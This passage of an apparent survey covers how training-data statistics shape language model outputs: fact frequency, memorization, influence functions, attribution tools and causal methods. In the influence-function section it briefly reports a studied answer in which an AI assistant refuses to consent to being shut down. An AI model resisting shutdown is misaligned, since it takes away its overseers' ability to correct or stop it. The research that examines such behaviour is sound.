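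These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't mean that a model learns an individual fact on its thousandth mention. A model can also answer correctly without a linear encoding. Given five solved examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the edits worked for only 44% of the stars. The average star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times in the entire corpus, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model answers so accurately. The number of mentions a fact needs evidently depends on the kind of fact, which is a reason not to treat BLOOM's 25% at 10 documents as a general limit.

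### Recall compared with translation and reasoning

Facts are an obvious case for counting because a corpus either pairs Dante with Florence or it doesn't. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) asked in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* whether counts explain as much about other tasks. They measured *distributional memorization*, which is how closely a model's output probabilities follow phrase frequencies in its corpus.

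To measure it, they first collected pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, that a separate text-embedding model rated as similar in meaning. For the Dante question, one such pair might be "the poet Dante" and "Florence". Counts from the corpus give an estimate of how likely the answer phrase is, given the question phrase:

P(Florence | the poet Dante) = C(the poet Dante, Florence) / C(the poet Dante)

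The numerator is the number of documents that contain both phrases, and the denominator is the number of times the question phrase occurs. The language model also assigns a probability to "Florence" given the question. Wang and colleagues ranked all the pairs in a task by each of these probabilities and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings are identical, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

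The researchers applied this analysis to Pythia models of many sizes on four tasks. These include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects; GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems; and WMT-09, a translation test covering several European languages.

| Task | Distributional memorization | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 | Falls |
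| MMLU, reasoning questions | Lower with three-word phrases, similar with five-word ones | Falls |
| WMT-09 translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never co-occur in the corpus |
| GSM8K | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

Larger models did better on every task, but they followed the corpus counts more closely only on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual recall depends on memorization, and that translation and reasoning improve through generalization.

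Wang and colleagues define "generalization" unusually, as the opposite of distributional memorization, so it includes any departure from the corpus counts, even into nonsense. This matters most for GSM8K, where the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. A model that can't solve the problems will also fail to follow the counts, so that failure isn't evidence of reasoning. The translation result is stronger because the larger models translated better while producing more combinations that no document in the corpus contains. Even on TriviaQA, a rank correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the rankings.

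In models above 410 million parameters, performance rose with the number of matching phrase pairs on all four tasks, not just TriviaQA. For GSM8K, so few answers were right that the researchers had to compare the wording of the models' solutions with that of the correct ones. For translation, they compared six languages, from Hungarian, with the fewest pairs, to French, with the most. A count could thus predict that a model would translate French better than Hungarian, but not which phrases it would choose. More text in a language may help a model learn the language, which it can then use in sentences that nobody has written before.

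Wang and colleagues also tried to exploit the difference. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in the prompt to make the wording either more or less common in the corpus. Common wording helped on TriviaQA, where OLMo-7B scored 36.4% with it and 29.8% with uncommon wording. On GSM8K, every model did better with uncommon wording, but never by more than 1.6 points, which is too small a gain to rely on.

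Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia models through training. Distributional memorization peaked partway through and then leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising. Their version of the measure was based on Liu and colleagues' method, which predicts each token from the longest matching run of text just before it. On TriviaQA, that run was five tokens or shorter in nearly nine out of ten cases, so it would often leave out the name that the question is about. The models therefore kept learning facts after they had stopped getting closer to the statistics of short phrases, but this doesn't show that they had stopped following how often question and answer entities co-occur.

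A pair count probably predicts whether a model will recall a fact better than it predicts whether the model will solve a new problem. A model has to learn a fact such as Dante's birthplace from its training text, and the number of times "Dante" and "Florence" appear together roughly measures how much relevant text there is. A math problem has no obvious pair to count. The texts that help a model solve it might be about other problems, and a phrase count would miss them.

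### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Mallen, Asai and colleagues used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the web discusses it, which avoided counting in a corpus. Their paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts and covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Page views can also be used to identify likely errors before anyone knows the answer.

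Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model tested and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model. The main exceptions were relations whose answers are easy to guess. Models often named the right country even for little-known subjects, apparently from clues in the subject's name, and they tended to answer "red" when a question asked for a color. Popularity predicts accuracy less well for these relations because a model can answer correctly without knowing the fact.

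Page views are a reasonable substitute only if popularity on Wikipedia matches frequency in the corpus a model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared relevant-document counts for TriviaQA across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is common in one large collection of web text is usually common in the others. But this also means that a model's accuracy would correlate with counts from a corpus it wasn't trained on nearly as well as with counts from its own, so the correlation alone can't establish that the model's training documents are responsible.

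The two teams disagreed about how much larger models help with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 model scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale helps mainly with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found a steady benefit even on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, where BLOOM's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues may have tested less obscure facts, since Mallen and colleagues note that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions. Both teams were pessimistic about scale as a practical solution. Extrapolating from BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people on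 the rare questions.

### Rare facts in current models

That forecast has not held up well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the best models have stored nearly all of them, including those from little-read pages. However, whether a model can produce a fact when asked still depends on the fact's popularity.

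They separated storage from recall as follows. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and let it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the Wikipedia text. If the fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask where the band first played, and two ask which band first played there. The model had to pass all four. Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, the results were:

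| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

"Reasoning" here means generating intermediate text before answering. This helped most with the rare facts but didn't close the gap. Any improvement is a little surprising, since the questions need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues argue that the extra text helps the model find what it has stored. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded.

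The storage figures call for caution. The lead-in text averaged 116 words, and a strong model may sometimes infer the answer from it, even though the researchers had screened out facts that seemed easy to guess. Developers also often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so a rare fact from a neglected Wikipedia page may still be far better covered than one that appears on a single personal website. Storage also remains a problem for small models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

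If Calderon and colleagues are right, a fact's frequency affects how easily the strongest models recall it more than whether they encode it. One possible reason is that frequent facts appear in more forms. Rewording a question made no significant difference in their tests, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it was reversed. A corpus with thousands of documents about a fact probably states it in both directions, while a corpus with only three may not. Nobody has tested this explanation by counting how often facts appear in each direction.

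Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, returned to counting documents and found a similar gap between partial and full recall. They looked for facts on which web sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some pages give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. Their test has 1,094 such questions, each with at least two answers that independent sources support. They asked 32 models these questions without giving them any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers on 52.4% of the questions and failed completely on only 2.4%. On nearly all of the rest, it gave one answer and left out the other.

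In a regression that included document counts for both answers, Pan and colleagues found that the counts helped predict whether a model failed completely, gave a partial answer or gave a complete one. A one-standard-deviation increase in documents for the more common answer was associated with a 10-point drop in complete failures and a 14-point rise in partial answers. The same increase for the less common answer was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. Documents supporting the more common answer seem to help a model recall something about the subject, while those supporting the less common answer seem to help it recall that a second answer exists. A total document count for the subject would hide this difference.

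Some of the facts in this test are well known, even though Pan and colleagues drew them from pages that a standard quality filter would throw out. Mother Teresa, for example, is famous, and they kept only answers that they could also find in authoritative sources. A model may also answer incompletely because it gives only the best-supported date, even when it has learned others. Allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to reason raised its share of complete answers by 14 points, so it had evidently learned more of the alternatives than it had been giving.

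The counts came from a public corpus used as a proxy for the unknown training data of most of the 32 models, so Pan and colleagues present their results as associations. Two of the models didn't require a proxy. The developers of OLMo 3 publish its training text, and its 32-billion-parameter version left 24% of the questions entirely unanswered or wrong, ten times the rate of Kimi K3. Researchers could check its failures against the documents it was trained on.

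## Tracing an output back to training documents

To trace one of OLMo 3's answers to its training documents, researchers would have to decide what connects a document to an answer, then search billions of documents. Suppose a model outputs "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." A page about a different scientist might share some of the answer's *wording*, such as "was born in Warsaw". A history of Poland that calls Warsaw Curie's birthplace shares the answer's *content* but little of its wording. A document has *influence* if training on it made the model more likely to give this answer. Either page could have influence, and so could a list of Polish chemists that gives nobody's birthplace. Researchers use different tools to look for wording, content and influence, and the results often differ.

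### Matching the wording

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that finds passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in its training data. It works with three OLMo models and has five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop partway through a word.
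2. It keeps the matches that are least likely to be chance repetitions of common words. To estimate this, it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match, so long matches and matches with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. For each of these matches, it retrieves up to ten documents, and picks ten at random if there are more.
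4. It merges matches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many keywords they share with the prompt and response, and colors them to show high, medium or low relevance.

Finding the matches takes the most work, since a response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible stretches of text. Instead of checking each one, the tool uses infini-gram's sorted index of the corpus to do one lookup per token. Each lookup searches for the text from that token to the end of the response. The corpus almost never contains that exact text, but the lookup finds where it would fall in alphabetical order, and one of the two entries next to that position must share the longest opening with it. The lookups can run at the same time.

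For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as on the topic of the conversation.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one line of its working in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorized it or worked it out, since anyone who writes this calculation in standard notation will produce nearly the same line. They justify the approach by assuming that documents with matching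 text are likely to be influential, but they don't test this. The lack of a match also doesn't rule out that a training document influenced the output, because a model can reword what it has learned.

### Searching for the same content

Researchers looking for documents with the same content usually start with keyword retrieval. The standard method, BM25, dates from the 1990s. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words, so "Curie" counts for much more than "born". It ignores word order and meaning, so a page about Curie leaving Warsaw for Paris could rank above one that gives her birthplace. Text-embedding models handle paraphrases better because they convert passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings.

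Neither method uses the model that produced the answer, so both would return the same documents for any model that gave that answer, including one that had never trained on them.

### Estimating influence

The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers use *influence functions*, which estimate the change from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a document d on an answer is

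I(d) = −∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(d, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The *loss* L(d, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the text of the document. Its gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the change in loss for a small increase in that parameter. The quantity f is the log probability of the answer given the prompt, and ∇f is the corresponding list for the answer. Without H<sup>−1</sup>, the formula would multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results and reverse the sign. The score would be high if the parameter changes that help the model predict the document also made the answer more likely.

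H is the *Hessian*, which describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus and more to those that would hardly affect them. The result approximates how f would change if the document counted slightly more in training and the parameters then settled at their new best values. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the document would raise the answer's log probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

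This calculation takes a lot of computation because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and describes each with much smaller matrices. They also left out the attention layers. The document gradients are slow to compute too, since the model has to process every document. Ranking a whole corpus for one answer takes about as much computation as pretraining, so researchers handle dozens of answers at once and usually search only a sample of the corpus.

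The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible loss, but developers stop training large models well before that point. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions often do not match the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate only how the model would change if it learned the document better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They checked their estimates against this change, not against retraining, and left open how well it reflects what happens in training.

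Their results suggest that most answers draw on many documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers they plotted for the largest model had a sequence scoring above 1.

The largest model's influential documents also shared less wording with the answers. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. A search for matching text would probably have missed this scene.

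Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. This fits with Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recall facts less well when a question reverses the direction of the original text. A count of documents that mention both Curie and Warsaw doesn't capture this order.

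### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

To test whether attribution methods find the right documents, researchers need cases where they already know the right documents. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created such cases by fine-tuning the model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia. They looked at facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, and assumed it had learned them from the sentences that state them. They scored each method by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the highest correct sentence.

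BM25 scored 0.776, while the best attribution method, which combined gradients with the model's internal representations, scored 0.677. That method worked better on the model before fine-tuning. This is odd because the model still got these facts wrong then, and the method is supposed to show where the model learned them. The likely reason is *saturation*. Once a model predicts a fact confidently, its gradient for that fact shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves little to compare.

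The ranking reversed when Akyürek and colleagues used facts about made-up entities and gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The gradient-based method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.877. In both tests, the attribution methods only had to rank a few hundred candidates per query, which always included the correct ones. They would probably have done worse on a whole corpus.

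Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a whole corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, which contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens under their tokenizer. They then traced 5,415 facts with a gradient-based method called TrackStar. It compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, so researchers can compute the gradients once, store them in 87 terabytes, and reuse them for every query.

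Chang and colleagues measured a passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten retrieved passages for each fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
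|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

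Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact often aren't the ones that most affect the model's answer. For example, when their model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, much as the models Mallen and colleagues tested seem to have guessed countries. Other results look like noise. When the model answered that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an ad for a comics podcast.

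The one-step test favors TrackStar, though, because it measures something close to what TrackStar uses to choose passages. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the answer's gradient, and a training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient. The test also measures the effect of repeating a passage at the end of training. A passage that taught the model a fact early on might add nothing when repeated, even if the model would never have learned the fact without it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples with the most influence on a model's past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

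### Tracing a procedure

Influence functions don't require researchers to choose which phrases to count, so they also suit math problems. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used them to compare factual questions with simple math in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. For every answer, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

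The researchers found the answer in influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. Such documents reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever numbers they contained. Most factual questions showed no such overlap.

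Ruis and colleagues say these documents teach *procedural knowledge*. They conclude that the models learn a method from the documents and apply it to new numbers. This is compatible with Razeghi and colleagues' results for uncommon numbers, because the method can still be unreliable.

Five million documents are only a small part of the corpus, so the sample may have missed documents that answer the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, found documents that contained intermediate steps of the solution but ranked outside the top 500. They found a full answer for only one question. So at least some of the arithmetic was available and had little influence. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is much weaker evidence that answers had little influence. The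 high ranking of documents about slopes for slope questions is still informative.

### Checks against retraining

An influence score predicts how retraining without a document would change a model, so the best test is to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain, and see whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers have mostly done this with fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. When Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

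In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method did poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. They also note that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior, which is a more basic problem.

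In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why attribution fails. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so that it could have learned each fact only from the documents about it, and varied one property of the data at a time. When each fact had one document, a gradient-based method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50 documents, TRAK ranked fewer than 10% of them in the top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% on the same test. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. Repeated facts and similarly formatted documents are both common in real corpora.

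Yu and colleagues think the problem is how these methods score a document. Usually only a few tokens state the fact, so averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The standard loss makes this worse, because each token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the tokens that state it contribute to the score, which is the saturation problem again. The researchers instead used the loss −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient doesn't have this factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one case, changing the loss alone moved a correct document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

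They then retrained models on Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data after removing the highest-ranked documents. A bigger drop in accuracy means a method found more of the documents the model depended on. With TRAK's rankings, accuracy dropped by 8% under the old scoring and by 40% under the new loss. With EK-FAC's rankings, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they changed both the loss and the averaging. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both used EK-FAC with the standard loss, so their rankings probably missed some important documents.

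*DataDignity* (2026) comes closer to pretraining conditions. It further pretrains chat models on fabricated encyclopedia articles, then tests whether attribution methods can identify the source of an answer among decoys. Neither benchmark repeats pretraining from the start. Kandpal and colleagues did retrain from scratch, but they chose which documents to delete by co-occurrence, so their experiment doesn't test influence scores.

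### From single documents to classes of documents

Suppose a model gives worse answers when a request mentions one group than when it mentions another. A researcher traces one of the worse answers and finds a hateful forum post about the first group near the top of the ranking. This is weak evidence that such posts cause the difference. Some document has to rank first even if every document has a tiny effect, and that document may be as irrelevant as the podcast advertisement. For the answers Grosse and colleagues examined in their 22-billion-parameter model, about half or more of the positive influence came from outside the top 1% of sequences. The same post might also have just as much influence on good answers, or on answers about the other group.

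Adding up influence over whole classes of documents would be more informative. Ruis and colleagues did something similar when they compared the sources of their top-ranked documents. For reasoning questions, pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared among those documents ten times as often as their share of the corpus would predict. To study groups, researchers could compare how much influence comes from lower-quality documents that mention one group, better documents that mention the same group, and documents that mention the other group.

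They would also need a measure of answer quality that fits the formula, where f has to change smoothly with the parameters. One option is

f = log P(better answer | request) − log P(worse answer | request)

The total influence of a class is the sum of I(d) over its documents. If lower-quality text about a group makes answers about that group worse, this class should have a clearly negative total when the request mentions that group, and a total much closer to zero when the same request mentions the other group.

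A large class of documents can have a large total just because of its size, so a fair comparison needs random sets of documents of the same size. The sum also has to include both positive and negative scores. Ruis and colleagues found that code was overrepresented both among the documents that made correct reasoning more likely and among those that made it less likely.

Adding up attribution scores cancels random errors but not systematic ones. Documents that mention a group share words with requests that mention it, and Yu and colleagues showed that similar-looking text can mislead attribution methods. Such an error could make documents about the group seem influential whatever their quality. Comparing lower-quality and better documents about the same group would remove some of this error, as long as both kinds of document use similar wording.

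Adding up influence scores also assumes that documents act independently. If thousands of posts make the same claim, each may get a score near zero even though removing them all would change the model. Like counts, scores from the pretraining corpus leave out the effects of post-training. A class total is therefore a prediction of how the answers would change if someone removed those documents and retrained the model.

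## How to show that a corpus statistic causes a behavior

Few researchers have the compute to measure the effect of a corpus statistic by changing a whole corpus and retraining the model, so they have looked for methods that need less. Some methods estimate the effect from a finished model and its unchanged corpus, while others retrain on only a small part of the data. Both approaches borrow from causal inference, the branch of statistics for separating causes from correlations.

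### Confounders and interventions

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ..." with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but he made his career in Chicago, and in the corpus his name appears with Chicago more often than with any other city. The model may have named the city that appears most often near his name, regardless of the words "was born in". One example can't show this, so researchers have to compare many people, who also differ in ways other than how often their names appear with each city.

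Fame makes it hard to tell whether models name a person's birthplace correctly *because* the corpus often mentions the two together. It is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. People write more about a famous person, so the name and the birthplace co-occur more often. The extra text also describes the person's parents and schools, which could help a model guess the birthplace even if the corpus rarely stated it. Models would then do better on people with high co-occurrence counts even if the counts had no effect.

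An *intervention* avoids this problem by deliberately changing the supposed cause. Judea Pearl's *do-notation* distinguishes the result of an intervention from an ordinary observation. Let X be 1 if a person's name and birthplace often co-occur and 0 if they seldom do, and let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly.

- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the share of correct answers for people who already have high counts.
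- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the share of correct answers the model would give if someone edited the corpus so that everyone had a high count, changed nothing else, and retrained it.

The *average treatment effect* is the difference between two such interventions:

ATE = E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = 0))

where E is the average. Under certain conditions, researchers can calculate it without editing anything. If Z stands for all the confounders, then

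P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In words, compare people who are equally famous, then average the results over everyone. Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 people:

| | High count | Low count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 famous people | 32 of 40 correct (80%) | 7 of 10 correct (70%) |
| 50 obscure people | 3 of 10 correct (30%) | 8 of 40 correct (20%) |
| Everyone, unadjusted | 70% | 30% |
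| Everyone, adjusted for fame | 55% | 45% |

The unadjusted difference is 40 points, mostly because four out of five people with high counts are famous. Adjusting for fame shows that a high count makes a difference of only 10 points among equally famous people.

The formula works only if Z includes every confounder. For example, if several people share a name, a string search will overstate how often the corpus mentions each of them, and the model may also confuse them. A researcher who didn't record shared names couldn't adjust for this, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

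Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If frequent co-occurrence makes a model confident about a person's birthplace, and that confidence leads it to answer correctly, then comparing only people whose birthplaces it is equally confident about would hide a real effect of co-occurrence. Researchers therefore draw a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each factor to every factor it directly affects, and use it to decide which factors to adjust for.

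### Estimating an effect from unchanged data

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied this method to 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. These small, older models fill in a blank in a sentence. They suited the study because they were trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, which the researchers could search. The original RoBERTa used text that its developers had not released, so the researchers trained their own version on the same text as BERT.

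In their causal graph, facts about the world and common ways of wording them lead to the sentences that make up the corpus. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and prompt together produce a prediction. A missing arrow from one factor to another means that the first has no direct effect on the second. The researchers discussed the graph until they agreed on it, so it records their assumptions.

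They tested three shortcuts a model might use. For each, the table gives the estimated average treatment effect in percentage points.

| Shortcut | What the model would do with "Barack Obama was born in ..." | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeat the city from a training sentence with this exact wording | 2.95 | 4.14 | 5.39 |
| Pattern and object | Name the city that appears most often with "was born in", whoever the person is | 12.42 | 9.27 | 16.62 |
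| Subject and object | Name the city that appears most often with Obama, whatever the question is | 18.54 | 19.81 | 5.83 |

(The paper prints the two terms of the average treatment effect in the opposite order, which would make these effects negative.)

To estimate the effects, the researchers used *matching*, which pairs each case where the supposed cause is present with the most similar case where it is absent. For instance, the Safari browser appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Safari–Apple is the most frequent pairing, so Safari–Google serves as its match. The researchers checked whether the model answered Apple for the first pairing and whether it answered Google for the second. They also sorted the counts into five ranges and adjusted for the range, to separate the effect of being the most frequent pairing from the effect of having a high count.

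Apple makes Safari, so a model asked who makes it can answer correctly even if it ignores the question. To detect such models, the researchers wrote 194 extra templates in which the usual answer is probably wrong, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]".

An object was 18.54 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's answer because it co-occurred with the subject more often than any other object did. The researchers treat this figure as the percentage of predictions that rely on the shortcut, but a difference between two averages doesn't show how many individual predictions depend on co-occurrence. The result was stable across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, with a mean of 17.83 points and a standard deviation of 0.58.

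They also tested their method on cases where they knew roughly what score to expect. A model that always used the shortcut would score 100, and one that always gave the correct answer would score 0.23 for subject and object. Untrained networks with random parameters scored within half a point of zero for subject and object, but between −3.5 and 3.6 for pattern and object. The smallest ALBERT model's effect of 3.1 for pattern and object falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the model uses the shortcut.

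The averages combine relations with very different effects. In the 25 copies of BERT-base, the subject-and-object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for capitals, but only 1.9 for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. The paper's example about Obama comes from a relation in which the shortcut hardly mattered. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an effect might be small because the model never retained the facts, uses some other shortcut, or learned the relation properly.

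The study's main weakness is that none of its models trained on a different version of the corpus. For subject-object co-occurrence, a case and its match have the same prompt and therefore the same prediction, so the estimate depends on how much more often the model outputs the most common companion than the next most common one. This difference measures the effect of co-occurrence only if the adjustment has removed every other reason for the model to output the most common companion more often.

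That seems doubtful for capitals. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, and both counts fall in the highest range. A model could prefer France because thousands of those sentences say that Paris is its capital, not because the names often appear close together. The extra templates only partly solve this problem. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of ..." with "France" may be following co-occurrence, or it may have learned the fact from explicit statements and ignored the "not".

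Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a strong assumption that they can't test, which is that they have observed every factor affecting both the supposed cause and the outcome. A *sensitivity analysis* can estimate how much an unobserved confounder could have biased a result, but they left this for later work.

### Changing pronouns during pretraining

Researchers who edit the training text choose what to change and can keep the rest the same, so they don't need a complete list of confounders. Biderman and colleagues, for example, reran the end of Pythia's training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They reran the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also reran the last 21%.

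Two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, measured the effect. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about two people, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

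On WinoBias, all four sizes chose the stereotyped pronoun less often after the swap, and the largest model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring anti-stereotyped ones. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most of all in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy, and Biderman and colleagues are unsure whether that reflects changes in the models or an unreliable test. The swap made the models only slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results.

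Biderman and colleagues' explanations of the two results are hard to reconcile. They suggest that larger models show less bias on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but for CrowS-Pairs they suggest that larger models learn biases more strongly because they capture correlations better.

Because only the pronouns differed between the two runs, the experiment is good evidence that pronoun frequency caused the change in scores. It is weaker evidence that the models lost their association between occupations and genders. After the swap, the training data had far more feminine pronouns in every context, so the models may have just become more likely to answer "her". If half of the questions have a feminine stereotype, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5 and looks unbiased. Such a shift can't easily explain why the largest model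 went past neutral, but it could account for much of the decline in the other models' scores.

### Altering only the relevant documents

Biderman and colleagues changed pronouns wherever they occurred. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a more targeted procedure:

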